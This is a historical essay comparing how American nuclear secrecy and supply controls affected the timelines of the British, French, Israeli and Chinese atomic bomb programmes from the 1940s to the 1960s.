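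The MAUD report did more for the American project than for the British one. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed his copy away without showing it to his scientists. In August 1941 Mark Oliphant, a member of MAUD, flew to the United States and took the results to the physicist Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, who pressed the case in Washington. According to Ord, the Americans had gone two years without considering a bomb that relied on fast neutrons, until the British told them that a uranium bomb relying on slow neutrons would fizzle.

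In October 1941 President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort to Churchill, who took two months to send a cool reply. By the time Churchill asked for an equal partnership in June 1942, the Americans had overtaken the British and no longer needed one. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, counts this among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with the United States. The US Army then took over the project and restricted the exchange of information almost entirely to gaseous diffusion and heavy water.

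Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial use it could make of atomic energy after the war. Britain had little to bargain with, since it spent only about half a million pounds on its project in 1943, while the Americans already expected theirs to cost more than a billion dollars.

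### What the British mission learned

Fakley counts 19 scientists in the British team at Los Alamos. Six of them led groups. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that made implosion symmetrical enough to work, and William Penney, who later ran the British bomb project, worked on the explosives. About 35 others joined Lawrence's team on electromagnetic separation. Groves said the United States could have managed without them, and Lee agrees that it would have built the bomb anyway. But the mission gave Britain people who knew how an implosion bomb worked because they had helped design one.

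The British knew much less about plutonium itself. Those at Los Alamos did not work in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy, and Fakley mentions no British team at Hanford, where the Americans produced it. A joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, under the physicist John Cockcroft, partly made up for this. Its staff designed the NRX research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, and began work on separating plutonium from spent fuel, but none of them had run a production plant.

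### The cut-off and the decision

In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders agreed on "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. In April 1946 President Truman told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that this did not oblige the United States to help Britain build a plant. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed that August, made this refusal law.

Lee reports a recent argument that the McMahon Act was less of a break than historians have assumed, because the Americans had wanted a monopoly ever since a bomb began to look feasible. Earlier restrictions support this view. The Army had cut the exchange in 1942, the British had stayed out of the plutonium groups during the war, and Truman had refused to help with a plant months before the Act passed. A milder Act would probably not have given Britain the Hanford drawings, so the delay attributed to the Act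 is better attributed to the longer American policy of seeking a monopoly.

Britain wanted a bomb before the Act was signed, so the Act did not cause that ambition. *Windscale*, published by Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, says that Britain had to develop its own capability after the Act ended collaboration. But Brown, in a chapter for Harvard's Belfer Center, dates British contingency plans for plutonium production to September 1945. That December, eight months before Truman signed the Act, ministers approved a plant able to supply fifteen bombs a year.

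A small committee of ministers, which met only once, formally decided to make the bomb on 8 January 1947. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, notes that the ministers knew the country could not afford the project, and that the spending ministers were absent. The committee also acted against the wishes of the United States, whose officials had argued that a nuclear plant in Britain would be insecure.

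### What the engineers had to work out again

Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of the plants, knew nothing about atomic energy when he took the job. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing, 1974) describes what he and the chemists then had to do. It consists of excerpts that a Canadian campaign group chose from the official history Gowing wrote with Lorna Arnold, so it focuses on Canada's part.

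The hardest problem was reprocessing. At the end of 1946 the British authorities asked a team of twelve chemists and chemical engineers in Canada, under Robert Spence, to devise an industrial process for it by September 1947. The only plutonium they had was in four irradiated rods from an American reactor, which had reached Montreal a year earlier. They extracted 20 milligrams, about enough to cover a pinhead, and finished devising the process on time.

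British research on separating plutonium went beyond repeating American work. The Americans had separated plutonium during the war by precipitation, which left the uranium in a form that was hard to recover. The Montreal chemists had already chosen solvent extraction, which draws the plutonium out into another liquid, because they thought it had a better future. Full access to Hanford's records might therefore not have saved the British all of this research, but it would have given them data on plutonium chemistry and the option of copying a plant that worked.

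Hinton had to design a full-scale plant from these test-tube results. The plant would run continuously behind thick concrete, and he believed nobody would be able to enter it for repairs. A pilot plant at Chalk River was supposed to confirm the process, but by the summer of 1949 it was a year late, partly because it depended on irradiated uranium from the NRX reactor. Gowing writes that research information was then six to twelve months behind Hinton's schedule. News of the pilot plant's first successful run arrived that June, on the morning of a crisis meeting.

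That figure of six to twelve months measures slippage against a schedule that Hinton drew up when he already knew the Americans would not help. The schedule therefore included any time he had allowed for doing the research afresh, so the figure is not an estimate of how long American secrecy delayed Britain. Hinton also made up the lost time. Windscale, the plutonium site on the Cumberland coast, produced its first piece of plutonium metal on 31 March 1952, the date he had promised, although it was not yet pure enough for a bomb.

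Hanford's engineers could also have answered British questions about reactors. In 1946 Lord Portal, who directed the British project, heard that the Hanford reactors had largely shut down because neutrons were damaging their graphite. Groves advised him not to build a reactor. Ministers spent part of that year considering an enrichment plant instead, which would cost £30–40 million, compared with about £20 million for the plutonium route. Construction at Windscale began only in September 1947, 21 months after the first approval. In 1948 an American reactor expert, Walter Zinn, visited Britain and explained enough about the graphite problem for the British to change the layout of the blocks they were already machining.

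The Act also worked as a supply control. Hinton's engineers wanted to cool the reactors with helium, but the main source was the United States, which would not supply it for weapons production, so they used air instead. The two reactors started in October 1950 and June 1951, and both made less plutonium than expected because of faulty design calculations.

Penney's team had an easier start, because it could follow the American implosion design closely. But Los Alamos had excluded the British from several subjects, including plutonium metallurgy, and the team's metallurgists could not be sure that their chosen plutonium alloy was practical until the end of 1951, when Harwell, the British research centre, made the first metal from Canadian plutonium.

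### Why the Soviet Union was faster

Both countries took the plutonium route and followed the American bomb design, so we can compare their progress step by step. We count the months from each country's decision.

| Step | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 1945 | January 1947 |
| First chain reaction at home | December 1946 (month 16) | August 1947 (month 7) |
| First production reactor starts | June 1948 (month 34) | October 1950 (month 45) |
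| Irradiated fuel enters reprocessing | December 1948 (month 40) | February 1952 (month 61) |
| First test | August 1949 (month 48) | October 1952 (month 69) |

Britain took less time than the Soviet Union to reach a chain reaction, but had fallen 11 months behind the Soviet pace by the time its first production reactor started, and fell another 10 behind before its chemists received irradiated fuel. From there it was as fast as the Soviet Union, although American secrecy had left it more ignorant of reprocessing than of any other subject. The separation plant was finished on schedule in April 1951 but handled no irradiated fuel for ten months. Some of that time presumably went on testing the plant, which nobody could enter once it had handled irradiated fuel. But late chemical research does not seem to have held up the British bomb in its last two years.

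Money explains some of the gap. Britain spent £44 million building its nuclear weapons facilities between January 1946 and March 1953. At the exchange rates of the time, that was between a tenth and a seventh of what the United States had spent on construction during the war. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since more than half the American money went on enrichment, which Britain's first bomb did not need. By 1949, Hinton was also not short of money. When he warned of failure, Portal replied that "even a million" on safety margins would be well spent, and Gowing comments that Hinton's problems went far deeper than money.

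Steel caused problems during construction of the separation plant, but the builders finished it on time. A general shortage was a greater risk in early 1947, when British factories were stopping for lack of coal. Staffing was a more persistent problem. Penney first asked for 220 people but needed nearly 500 by mid-1948, and the government had to take them from other military research, including guided missiles. Scientists returning from Canada distrusted government service so much that many joined Harwell only because Cockcroft would run it.

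The project was short of staff partly because it lacked priority in practice. British ministers had said the plutonium plant was of the highest urgency, but the Royal Air Force could still refuse to give up an airfield that Penney wanted for his laboratory. Beria's officials did not have to accept such refusals. Caution also caused part of the British delay. The British left spent fuel under water for 150 days before handling it, while Soviet chemists had worked without shielding.

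Britain also avoided the Soviet Union's worst problem, finding uranium, because it had ore from the Belgian Congo from the start. It was still slower than the Soviet Union, which suggests that lower spending and lower priority explain most of the difference.

Britain, though an ally, lacked much the same knowledge as the Soviet Union. Britain had bomb designers from Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs, who reported from the same laboratory and later worked at Harwell. But neither had practical knowledge of making plutonium, which mattered most for the timetable and which Soviet spies found almost impossible to steal.

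The cut-off of 1946 may still have delayed Britain more than it delayed the Soviet Union. Without it, Britain might have received reactor data, plutonium samples and visits from Hanford's engineers, while the Soviet Union would have received none of these. With that help, Britain would probably have avoided the arguments of 1946 and the faulty reactor calculations. It would still have had to build the plants, and the first Windscale reactor alone took three years. Britain's bomb might have come about a year earlier, perhaps a little more. This is a guess, and it assumes that Penney's team could also have been ready sooner. The team received its first explosive lenses only in 1952, though it may have been working to the date when the plutonium was due.

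American secrecy after 1945 therefore seems to have delayed Britain by about a year and the Soviet Union by only months. That difference can explain at most part of why Britain took 21 months longer than the Soviet Union.

The wartime partnership, by contrast, helped Britain's programme. Fakley, a defence ministry scientist, writes that the post-war programme would have been very different without it, and the Encyclopedia of Military Science credits it with making the British bomb relatively economical. If the years at Los Alamos saved Britain more time than it lost to the later cut-off, it was still better off than a country that had never taken part.

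### Uranium as bargaining power

Britain had one thing that the Americans needed, a claim on the Congo's uranium. British investors owned 30% of the company that mined it, and the two governments bought the ore jointly. All of it went to the United States during the war, but from March 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally. Britain received about 1,370 tonnes by the end of that year. A further stockpile grew at Springfields in Lancashire, although nobody had an immediate use for it.

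The growing stockpile was the main reason the Americans reopened negotiations. Under the Modus Vivendi, an agreement of January 1948, the United States took all the Congo ore for 1948 and 1949, and Britain got a limited exchange of technical information that did not include the help with production plants it had sought since 1945. Britain could not easily spare the ore, since a shortage of uranium forced it to cancel a reactor in 1949.

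The ore agreement was due to expire at the end of 1949, soon after the first Soviet test. The Americans offered to supply Britain with bombs if it stopped making its own, but Britain refused to depend on another country for them. It proposed instead a full exchange of information, with American bombs stored in Britain under British control. This would have given it usable weapons well before its own target of late 1952. Several senior Americans opposed the plan, and Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 helped to end it. By then new mines in South Africa, Australia and Portugal were also making Congo ore less important. The American need for uranium had led to negotiations twice, but Britain gained only the limited exchange of 1948 from them.

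### The exchange of 1958

The United States resumed full cooperation on weapons only in 1958, after Congress amended the law. A British Academy paper attributes the change to Britain's weapon tests in the Pacific, which included its first hydrogen bombs and had demonstrated its technical competence.

Fakley writes that when the two sides compared their weapon designs, their work of the previous eleven years was remarkably similar. He had reason to be generous to the British programme, and Penney himself edited the article. But if Fakley is broadly right, British scientists had independently found most of the main principles that the Act was meant to protect before the Americans began to share them again.

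## France and Israel: one programme that fed another, 1945–1967

France tested its first atomic bomb at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, in February 1960. It was not a partner in the Manhattan Project, so it started with less American knowledge than Britain did. But a few French scientists had joined the wartime work in Canada, and with their help France built its own plant for making plutonium. In 1957, before that plant was running, French officials agreed to help Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Israel reportedly assembled its first nuclear devices in May 1967.

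### What the scientists brought home

French physicists were among the leaders in fission research until Germany invaded in 1940. According to CEA/DAM (2025), a history by the weapons directorate of the French atomic energy commission, Joliot-Curie's team filed three secret patents in May 1939, weeks after ignoring Szilard's request for silence. One covered nuclear explosives. The team also obtained eight tonnes of uranium oxide from the Belgian Congo and 185 litres of heavy water from Norway. The heavy water, which like graphite can serve as a moderator, was the entire world stock at the time. Two members of the team, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, took it to Britain in June 1940.

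Five French scientists went on to work in the Allied programme in North America. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who specialised in extracting plutonium, was probably the most useful of them for a future bomb. Another chemist, Jules Guéron, briefed General de Gaulle on the Manhattan Project during the general's visit to Canada in July 1944, so de Gaulle, who headed the provisional French government, knew about the bomb a year before Hiroshima.

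On 18 October 1945 de Gaulle created the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique (CEA), an atomic energy commission whose founding order named national defence among its purposes. The CEA could draw on people who had worked in the Allied programme, but it had hardly any uranium or money, and no French government decided to build a bomb for another nine years.

### Nine years without a decision

The calendar lag of 14 years and 7 months divides roughly as follows.

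| Period | Length | The French programme at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 1945 – July 1952 | 7 years | Research and prospecting, with no plan to make plutonium in quantity |
| July 1952 – December 1954 | 2½ years | Plutonium production approved, officially for energy |
| December 1954 – summer 1959 | 4½ years | Building reactors and a reprocessing plant, with weapon design alongside |
| Summer 1959 – February 1960 | 7 months | Plutonium in hand, final work on the weapon |

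Politics explains much of the delay in the first seven years. Joliot-Curie, the CEA's first scientific head, was a communist who opposed making bombs, and the government dismissed him in April 1950. His successor, Francis Perrin, argued against plutonium-producing reactors as late as July 1951 because they might be used for military purposes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) guide to French nuclear forces also cites unstable governments and lack of money, and suggests that American aid made a French bomb seem less necessary.

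American ore purchases were an obstacle too. *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* (Li, 2022) describes how France lost access to the Congo uranium that Joliot-Curie's team had used before the war. In July 1946 American intelligence thought that France, with no large deposits and no foreign supplier, could not start an atomic programme soon. The CEA had already begun training prospectors in December 1945, with a first class of fifty. They walked in lines 25 metres apart, took a radiation reading every five metres, and could cover 20 hectares a day. In November 1948 they confirmed an important vein at La Crouzille, near Limoges. By 1955 France was the largest uranium producer in Western Europe.

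French mines had produced only 60 tons of uranium by September 1952, and the first production reactor would need about 90. This shortage would have made it very hard to fuel a reactor for a bomb programme begun in 1947, but no French government wanted a bomb then, so it is hard to say that the shortage delayed the bomb directly. It may have done so indirectly, since more uranium could have brought forward the civilian plan that eventually supplied the bomb's plutonium.

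Félix Gaillard, a junior minister, put the plan together in 1951, and parliament approved it in July 1952 with 37.7 billion francs over five years. It provided for two graphite reactors and a reprocessing plant. Li argues that the choice of plutonium was a civilian one. The CEA's scientists knew little about enrichment, could not expect funding for an enrichment plant and lacked the uranium to supply one. Goldschmidt's wartime work had taught them something about extracting plutonium. Reflets de la physique's *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* puts more weight on Pierre Guillaumat, the CEA's chief administrator from 1951, who pursued energy and defence together. Members of parliament could see that the plan might lead to nuclear weapons. Communist deputies proposed an amendment forbidding France to make them, and a large majority rejected it.

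Draft European treaties came closer to stopping the French programme than American secrecy did. The draft treaty for a European Defence Community would have limited each member state to making 500 grams of plutonium a year, while the first French production reactor was expected to make about 15 kilograms. An early draft of the treaty creating Euratom, a common European atomic energy body, would have required a member to get the others' consent before starting a bomb programme. Guillaumat fought both provisions, and neither took effect.

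### Building the plants and the weapon

Within days of Mendès France's meeting in December 1954, the CEA had a secret weapons office. The French secret service paid for the office's site outside Paris under a cover story. Mendès France fell from power in February 1955, but in May the next government assigned 100 billion francs to military uses of atomic energy, more than twice the budget of the 1952 plan. Guy Mollet opposed a French bomb when he became prime minister in 1956, but changed his mind that year. In November, American and Soviet pressure forced France and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal.

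Construction at Marcoule, in the Rhône valley, had begun in 1954, and the first reactor started in January 1956, though ruptured fuel elements kept it below full power. Reprocessing caused more trouble. The CIA's *The French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1959) reports that the reprocessing plant was finished in July 1958 but reached production scale only around January 1959. Kilogram quantities of usable plutonium probably became available in the summer of 1959. The analysts attributed the delay to problems with chemical separation and to plutonium unsuitable for weapons, but they did not know what had gone wrong in the plant. French accounts give earlier dates. CEA/DAM has the plant in service by January 1958, and Li dates its first gram of plutonium to July and its first deliveries to the weapon builders to November. All of these dates may be right, since a plant can start up and deliver small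 amounts long before it has made enough for a bomb.

The weapon designers spent some of this time waiting. Army explosives specialists had begun theoretical studies in 1951, and Li writes that they had workable implosion systems by 1957 or 1958. The metallurgists were further behind because they had never shaped plutonium for a weapon, and there was a limit to what they could learn before the plant delivered any.

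French officials asked the United States and Britain for help with weapon design and got very little. The CIA says they received mostly unclassified information and test equipment, and calls the French bomb "an almost completely native effort". In 1958 a change in American law reopened cooperation with Britain, but it covered only allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, which excluded France. But according to Li, data from American counterparts contributed to a late change in the French design.

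American secrecy probably delayed the French bomb by some months after 1954, and by a year at the very most. American advice on running a reprocessing plant might have shortened the trouble at Marcoule, which lasted about a year. But the test might not have come a full year earlier, because Gaillard's order of April 1958 had told the CEA and the armed forces to be ready in the first quarter of 1960, and they met that date. The test site and the calculations also took time, and new computers for predicting the yield arrived only in 1959. France had been shut out more completely than Britain, but its delay was no longer, because some of its chemists had trained in the wartime programme and the Geneva conference of 1955 had made much of the reactor science public.

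### Why Israel turned to France

Israel's first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, was thinking about atomic weapons in 1948, when the country had about 650,000 people. The following year the government sent six young scientists abroad to study nuclear physics. In *Avner Cohen's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the leading historian of the Israeli programme says that the atomic energy commission founded in 1952 had little more than hope. Some of the younger scientists thought its chairman, the chemist Ernst David Bergmann, was a dreamer.

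Ben-Gurion returned to power in 1955 and ordered a secret study of how Israel could build the infrastructure for nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), Bergmann wanted Israel to rely on itself, but Peres thought it could not reinvent everything and should seek the most complete package it could get from a foreign supplier.

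Israel first sought help from the United States. In July 1955 it became the second country to sign a research agreement under Atoms for Peace. A year later Bergmann asked for a 10-megawatt natural-uranium reactor and 10 tons of heavy water. Because such a reactor could make plutonium, the Atomic Energy Commission was willing to supply it only under a new agreement with stricter safeguards. Israel dropped the request. This supply control, rather than secrecy, was the obstacle, and it delayed Israel by about a year at most, since Peres was already talking to the French. Israel later bought a small American research reactor, which also helped conceal the larger project.

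In September 1956 the French and Israeli atomic energy commissions agreed in principle on the sale of a small research reactor to Israel. The next month, the two countries' leaders gave the sale political approval at Sèvres, where they and Britain were secretly planning to attack Egypt. The Soviet Union threatened all three countries during the fighting, and neither France nor Israel had nuclear weapons to answer with. A much larger agreement followed in September 1957. According to Cohen, Peres got the French signature hours after the French government had lost a confidence vote, and the documents were backdated to make the signature look legitimate.

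Peres also learned from the French how to run such a project, and he used their method in Israel. French officials had approved research, sites and budgets one at a time, without asking for an open decision to build a bomb, which would have given opponents a chance to fight it.

### The reactor, the hidden plant and the heavy water

French engineers helped to design and build the complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert, around a reactor that was officially for research. In December 1960 the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told the American secretary of state that Dimona was a "replica" of Marcoule. That can be only loosely true, because the Marcoule reactors used graphite and Dimona's used heavy water. But Israel got the same combination of a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

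*How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) calls the reprocessing plant a secret within a secret. The underground plant was six storeys deep, and few people on either side of the agreement knew that it was part of the project. French officials first publicly acknowledged in 1986 that France had helped build the plant, according to a National Security Archive text reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library.

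The heavy water came from Norway, which signed a secret agreement with Israel in June 1959 for a sale that went through Britain. Israel had very little uranium apart from what it might extract from phosphate rock. Couve de Murville said that France would supply the raw materials and take back any plutonium the reactor made. Israel reprocessed the spent fuel instead of returning it.

Israel also allegedly obtained highly enriched uranium from NUMEC, a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, though this is disputed. *In 1974 CIA Claimed Israeli Nuclear Missiles Could Hit Neighbors*, a 2018 article on Antiwar.com, presents the diversion as established by a 1974 American intelligence estimate. The article is partisan and not enough to settle the matter. Even if the allegation is true, it does not explain the date of Israel's first devices, because their cores were plutonium from Dimona.

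### Eight American visits

Israel kept Dimona secret mainly from the United States, the country most likely to press France to stop. American diplomats first heard of the reactor from an American company official in the summer of 1960. That September, an Israeli official on a helicopter tour told the American ambassador that the building site was a textile plant. In November, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, a French atomic energy official denied that France was helping Israel to build a power reactor, which was strictly true because Dimona was not a power reactor.

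Cohen and Burr think that if the Americans had found out about the project a year or two earlier, their pressure on France and Norway might have ended it. This is plausible but far from certain. The Eisenhower administration had only weeks left in office when it found out, and it did little more than ask questions and encourage inspections. An administration with more time might have pushed harder, though France might still have refused.

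In December 1960, American analysts correctly reported that Israel's nuclear project included a reprocessing plant (Burr and Cohen 2024, *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*). All known later reports treated the question as unsettled until the late 1960s, and historians do not know why. In another estimate from December 1960, analysts predicted that Israel would produce weapons-grade plutonium in 1963–64, or possibly 1962, but it did so in 1966. They had made the opposite error with the Soviet bomb, which came sooner than they forecast.

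President Kennedy pressed Israel to accept regular visits, and American scientists went to Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. The staff spent weeks before each visit making the reactor look like a research centre. In 1965, the year Israel finished the reprocessing plant, the Israeli director said that the spent fuel would probably go back to France. The 1966 visitors found no sign of reprocessing but acknowledged a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about three kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit.

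In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that a reprocessing plant was finished or nearly finished, and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. State Department analysts thought parts of this plausible and asked the next inspection team to look into it. In April the team reported that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction.

The visits do not seem to have delayed Israel's production of plutonium. American pressure may have had more effect on what Israel did with the plutonium. In a memorandum of March 1965, Prime Minister Levi Eshkol promised the United States that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. He ruled out a test partly because it would break this promise.

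### May 1967 and the disputed date

Cohen writes in *Crossing the Threshold* that Israel could have tested a bomb in the second half of 1966. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in Sinai, and Israeli leaders feared an attack on Dimona. Technical teams then assembled their few plutonium cores and other components into improvised explosive devices. Cohen and Burr give the number as two or three. War began on 5 June, and Israel won it in six days without using them.

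Yitzhak Ya'akov, then the colonel who linked the army with the nuclear project, described a plan to explode a device in an unpopulated place as a warning if Israel faced destruction. Avner Cohen recorded his account in *Interview with Yitzhak 'Ya’tza' Ya’akov by Avner Cohen* (1999) and published most of it in 2017. Space Daily's *Research questions whether Israel considered 1967 atomic blast* reports that an Israeli minister who had written a history of the war dismissed the claim. Cohen also warns against relying too much on one person's memory decades later. The evidence that Israel assembled the devices does not depend on Ya'akov's account of the plan, and Cohen had already described the assembly in 2007. But nobody outside Israel has seen the official records, and the designers could not be sure that an untested device would work.

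The length of Israel's project depends on which start and end dates one accepts.

| Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1955: Ben-Gurion orders the study | May 1967: first devices | About 12 years |
| September 1957: agreement with France | May 1967: first devices | Just under 10 years |
| 1958: Hymans's start | May 1967: first devices | About 9 years |
| 1958: Hymans's start | 1973: end implied by Hymans's figure | 15 years |

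The 15-year figure comes from Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, which bases its dates on an earlier dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. Hymans ends a successful project at the first test or, if there was none, when operational weapons enter service. A device that technicians improvise in a crisis does not clearly qualify. Israel was also politically undecided in 1967. Cohen thinks Eshkol might still have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the war had not happened, and his successor, Golda Meir, finally decided against it.

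Foreign intelligence cannot settle the date. In 1974, West German intelligence could tell its chancellor only that Israel would have had enough plutonium for four or five bombs after 1970, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*.

The better end date for measuring delay is 1967, because by then Israel had the plutonium and a design that its engineers were prepared to assemble. How long it then took to turn that capability into a deployed force depended largely on politics. The choice of end date matters less for Hymans's averages. The seven projects that began before 1970 took a mean of 7.6 years if Israel's is counted as 15 years, and 6.7 if it is counted as nine.

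### Why France helped, and what it left to Israel

France's help counts as sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning state help with weapon design, fissile material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found that the supplier's strategic position best explained why states give such help, and he found no support for economic motives. He argues that a new nuclear state most restricts powers that could otherwise send forces into its region. A state is therefore more likely to help if it could not project power over the recipient anyway, if the two have a common enemy, and if the superpowers have little leverage over the supplier.

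France met the first two conditions quite well in 1957. It had just failed at Suez, where it had fought Egypt alongside Israel. The third is more doubtful, since both governments hid the agreement because they feared American pressure. Only a few French officials knew about the reprocessing plant, so this was not a considered choice by the whole French state. Some of them also hoped to gain knowledge in return. Cohen found that some French officials believed Israel could get them American atomic secrets through Jewish scientists in the United States. He doubts that much came of it. But if he is right about the motive, American secrecy gave France a reason to help Israel.

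Israel had to do some of the work itself. France was more than two years from its own first test when it signed the agreement, so it had no proven bomb design to hand over. RAFAEL, a separate Israeli defence research body founded in 1958, worked on the weapon while Dimona made the plutonium. Israeli crews also had to run the plants. An accident at Dimona in December 1966 killed a worker and contaminated a sensitive area for weeks.

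Even with French help, Israel took more than eight years to get from the 1957 agreement to weapons-grade plutonium, while France had taken seven from the approval of its plutonium plan. The help mostly saved Israel research and design work, for which it had very few people. Without a supplier, Israel might have needed many more years or given up. France had spent the decade after the war finding its own uranium and developing its own reactors and plutonium chemistry, partly because the United States would not share. It could then pass the results to Israel as finished plants, and American secrecy could no longer keep that knowledge from a much smaller country.

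## China: Soviet help given and withdrawn, 1955–1964

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, in the desert of Xinjiang. Its calendar lag was 19 years and 3 months, and its project duration was 9 years and 9 months, counting from the leadership's decision in January 1955. Like Israel, China had a foreign supplier of plants and training. But the Soviet Union withdrew in 1960 with most of the promised plants unfinished, so China lost access to knowledge and equipment at the same time. The break has a precise date, but its effect is harder to estimate because a famine struck China in the same years.

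### Help in return for support

Mao Zedong asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954. Khrushchev said China could rely on Soviet bombs, but offered a small research reactor. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian records to argue that Khrushchev made the offer because he wanted Mao's backing against rivals at home. On 15 January 1955 Mao and other party leaders, encouraged by discoveries of uranium in China, approved a weapons programme. They planned from the start to use Soviet help intended for peaceful purposes to build a bomb.

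In April 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to supply a reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) and to train Chinese physicists. Other agreements covered uranium prospecting and nuclear plants. From 1956 leading Chinese physicists worked at a new joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt to remove him, and Mao quickly supported him. On 15 October the Soviet Union promised equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, the uranium hexafluoride gas to start it, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. A further agreement in September 1958 scheduled the projects for completion in 1959 or 1960.

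Khrushchev's insecurity at home explains the timing of this generosity better than two other explanations do, because the help shrank once his position was safe. An older explanation is that the Soviet Union needed Chinese uranium, but Shen and Xia found that in 1956, a year before it promised the bomb, it proposed to give up its investment in China's uranium mines. Kroenig's theory of why states give sensitive nuclear assistance does not fit well either. The two countries had a common enemy, but the Soviet Union could send its own army into China and so had much to lose from a Chinese bomb.

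### The refusal and the withdrawal

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. During the crisis an American Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding. The Chinese kept it for months before giving it to the Soviets without its heat-seeking sensor. Khrushchev began to regret his promise.

Soviet officials first asked China to build a special storeroom for the bomb model, then complained that the storeroom was not secure enough. According to a Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about six months. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would suspend delivery to avoid endangering talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban, and offered to reconsider in two years. Chinese officials later code-named their first bomb 596, after the year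 and month of this refusal. The Soviet specialists stayed for another year under tighter restrictions, and the last of them left China's nuclear industry by 23 August 1960.

Only nine of 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised were complete that September. Another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), an American government translation of the official Chinese history, gives the most detailed account of individual plants. It stresses self-reliance but openly describes what the Soviets had already supplied.

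| Part of the programme | What China had by August 1960 | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Mines, and experience of prospecting with Soviet geologists | The promised hexafluoride and a plant to make it |
| Enrichment | A Soviet-designed plant at Lanzhou with most of its equipment | Some important components, technical papers and practice in running it |
| Plutonium | The concrete base of a reactor | Most of the reactor design, its key equipment and a settled reprocessing method |
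| Weapon design | Lectures by Soviet bomb designers | The model and its blueprints |

The lectures may have been nearly as useful to China as the model. In 1958 Moscow allowed each visiting designer to describe only the part he had worked on for the 1951 bomb, the first of Soviet design. Together they explained critical mass, the blast wave and the construction of the explosive charge, so China had received the principles of an implosion bomb before the break. Khrushchev's later claim that "we kept no secrets" from the Chinese was still untrue. Some Soviet advisers were so afraid of revealing too much that they repeated what had already been in the newspapers.

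### Why uranium came first

The Soviet Union, Britain and France had all begun with plutonium. China started on both plutonium and enriched uranium. In August 1960 the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was nearly complete, while the plutonium reactor was little more than a slab. The ministry in charge therefore concentrated on Lanzhou and halted construction of the reactor until 1962.

Finishing the Lanzhou plant took more than three years. It pumped corrosive hexafluoride through thousands of gaseous diffusion machines in sequence, and even small leaks could ruin the process. In January 1961 survey teams began checking the plant and found 1,395 problems. Workers later replaced more than 5,000 valves and sealed over 10,000 leaks. Other factories had to make the components that had never arrived. The remaining auxiliary systems were ready only in November 1962, and operators began starting the machines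 in groups the next month. On 14 January 1964 the plant produced its first uranium enriched enough for a bomb.

The missing hexafluoride caused much less trouble. Two research institutes built small, simple production lines, and the last began trial production in December 1960, a year before Lanzhou first needed the gas. Working on these lines also gave staff the experience to build a proper plant.

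China also improved on some Soviet plans. The original start-up sequence at Lanzhou would have been too slow for a test in 1964, so Chinese theorists recalculated it and saved half a year. For reprocessing, the Soviet Union had proposed precipitation, which Britain had rejected in the 1940s. Chinese engineers had suggested solvent extraction in January 1959, before the break, and eventually adopted it.

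### How long the withdrawal delayed the bomb

The schedules from before and after the break seem to show a huge loss.

| When set | Plan or forecast |
|---|---|
| March 1957 | China to have a small but complete nuclear industry before 1962 |
| September 1958 | Soviet-aided projects complete in 1959 or 1960 |
| June 1959 | Soviet forecast that fissile material was at least two years away |
| After July 1959 | A breakthrough in three years, command of the technology in five, bombs in stock in eight |
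| Late 1962 | First explosion by 1964 |

Comparing China's schedules from before and after the refusal reveals little about the length of the delay. Under the 1958 schedule, the plants would have opened in 1960, and China might have had a bomb in 1961 or 1962. The plan made after the refusal set a target five or six years later, in 1967, but that was for a stock of bombs, which takes longer than a first test. The 1958 schedule also dates from the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise at extreme speed, when officials set many targets that nobody could meet. Soviet engineers on the site thought that even installing Lanzhou's main equipment in 1959 was basically impossible. The Chinese managed to begin in the last days of that December, after 1,400 people had cleaned the building for 24 hours without a break. The long list of faults found in 1961 suggests that some of the rushing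 did not save time in the end.

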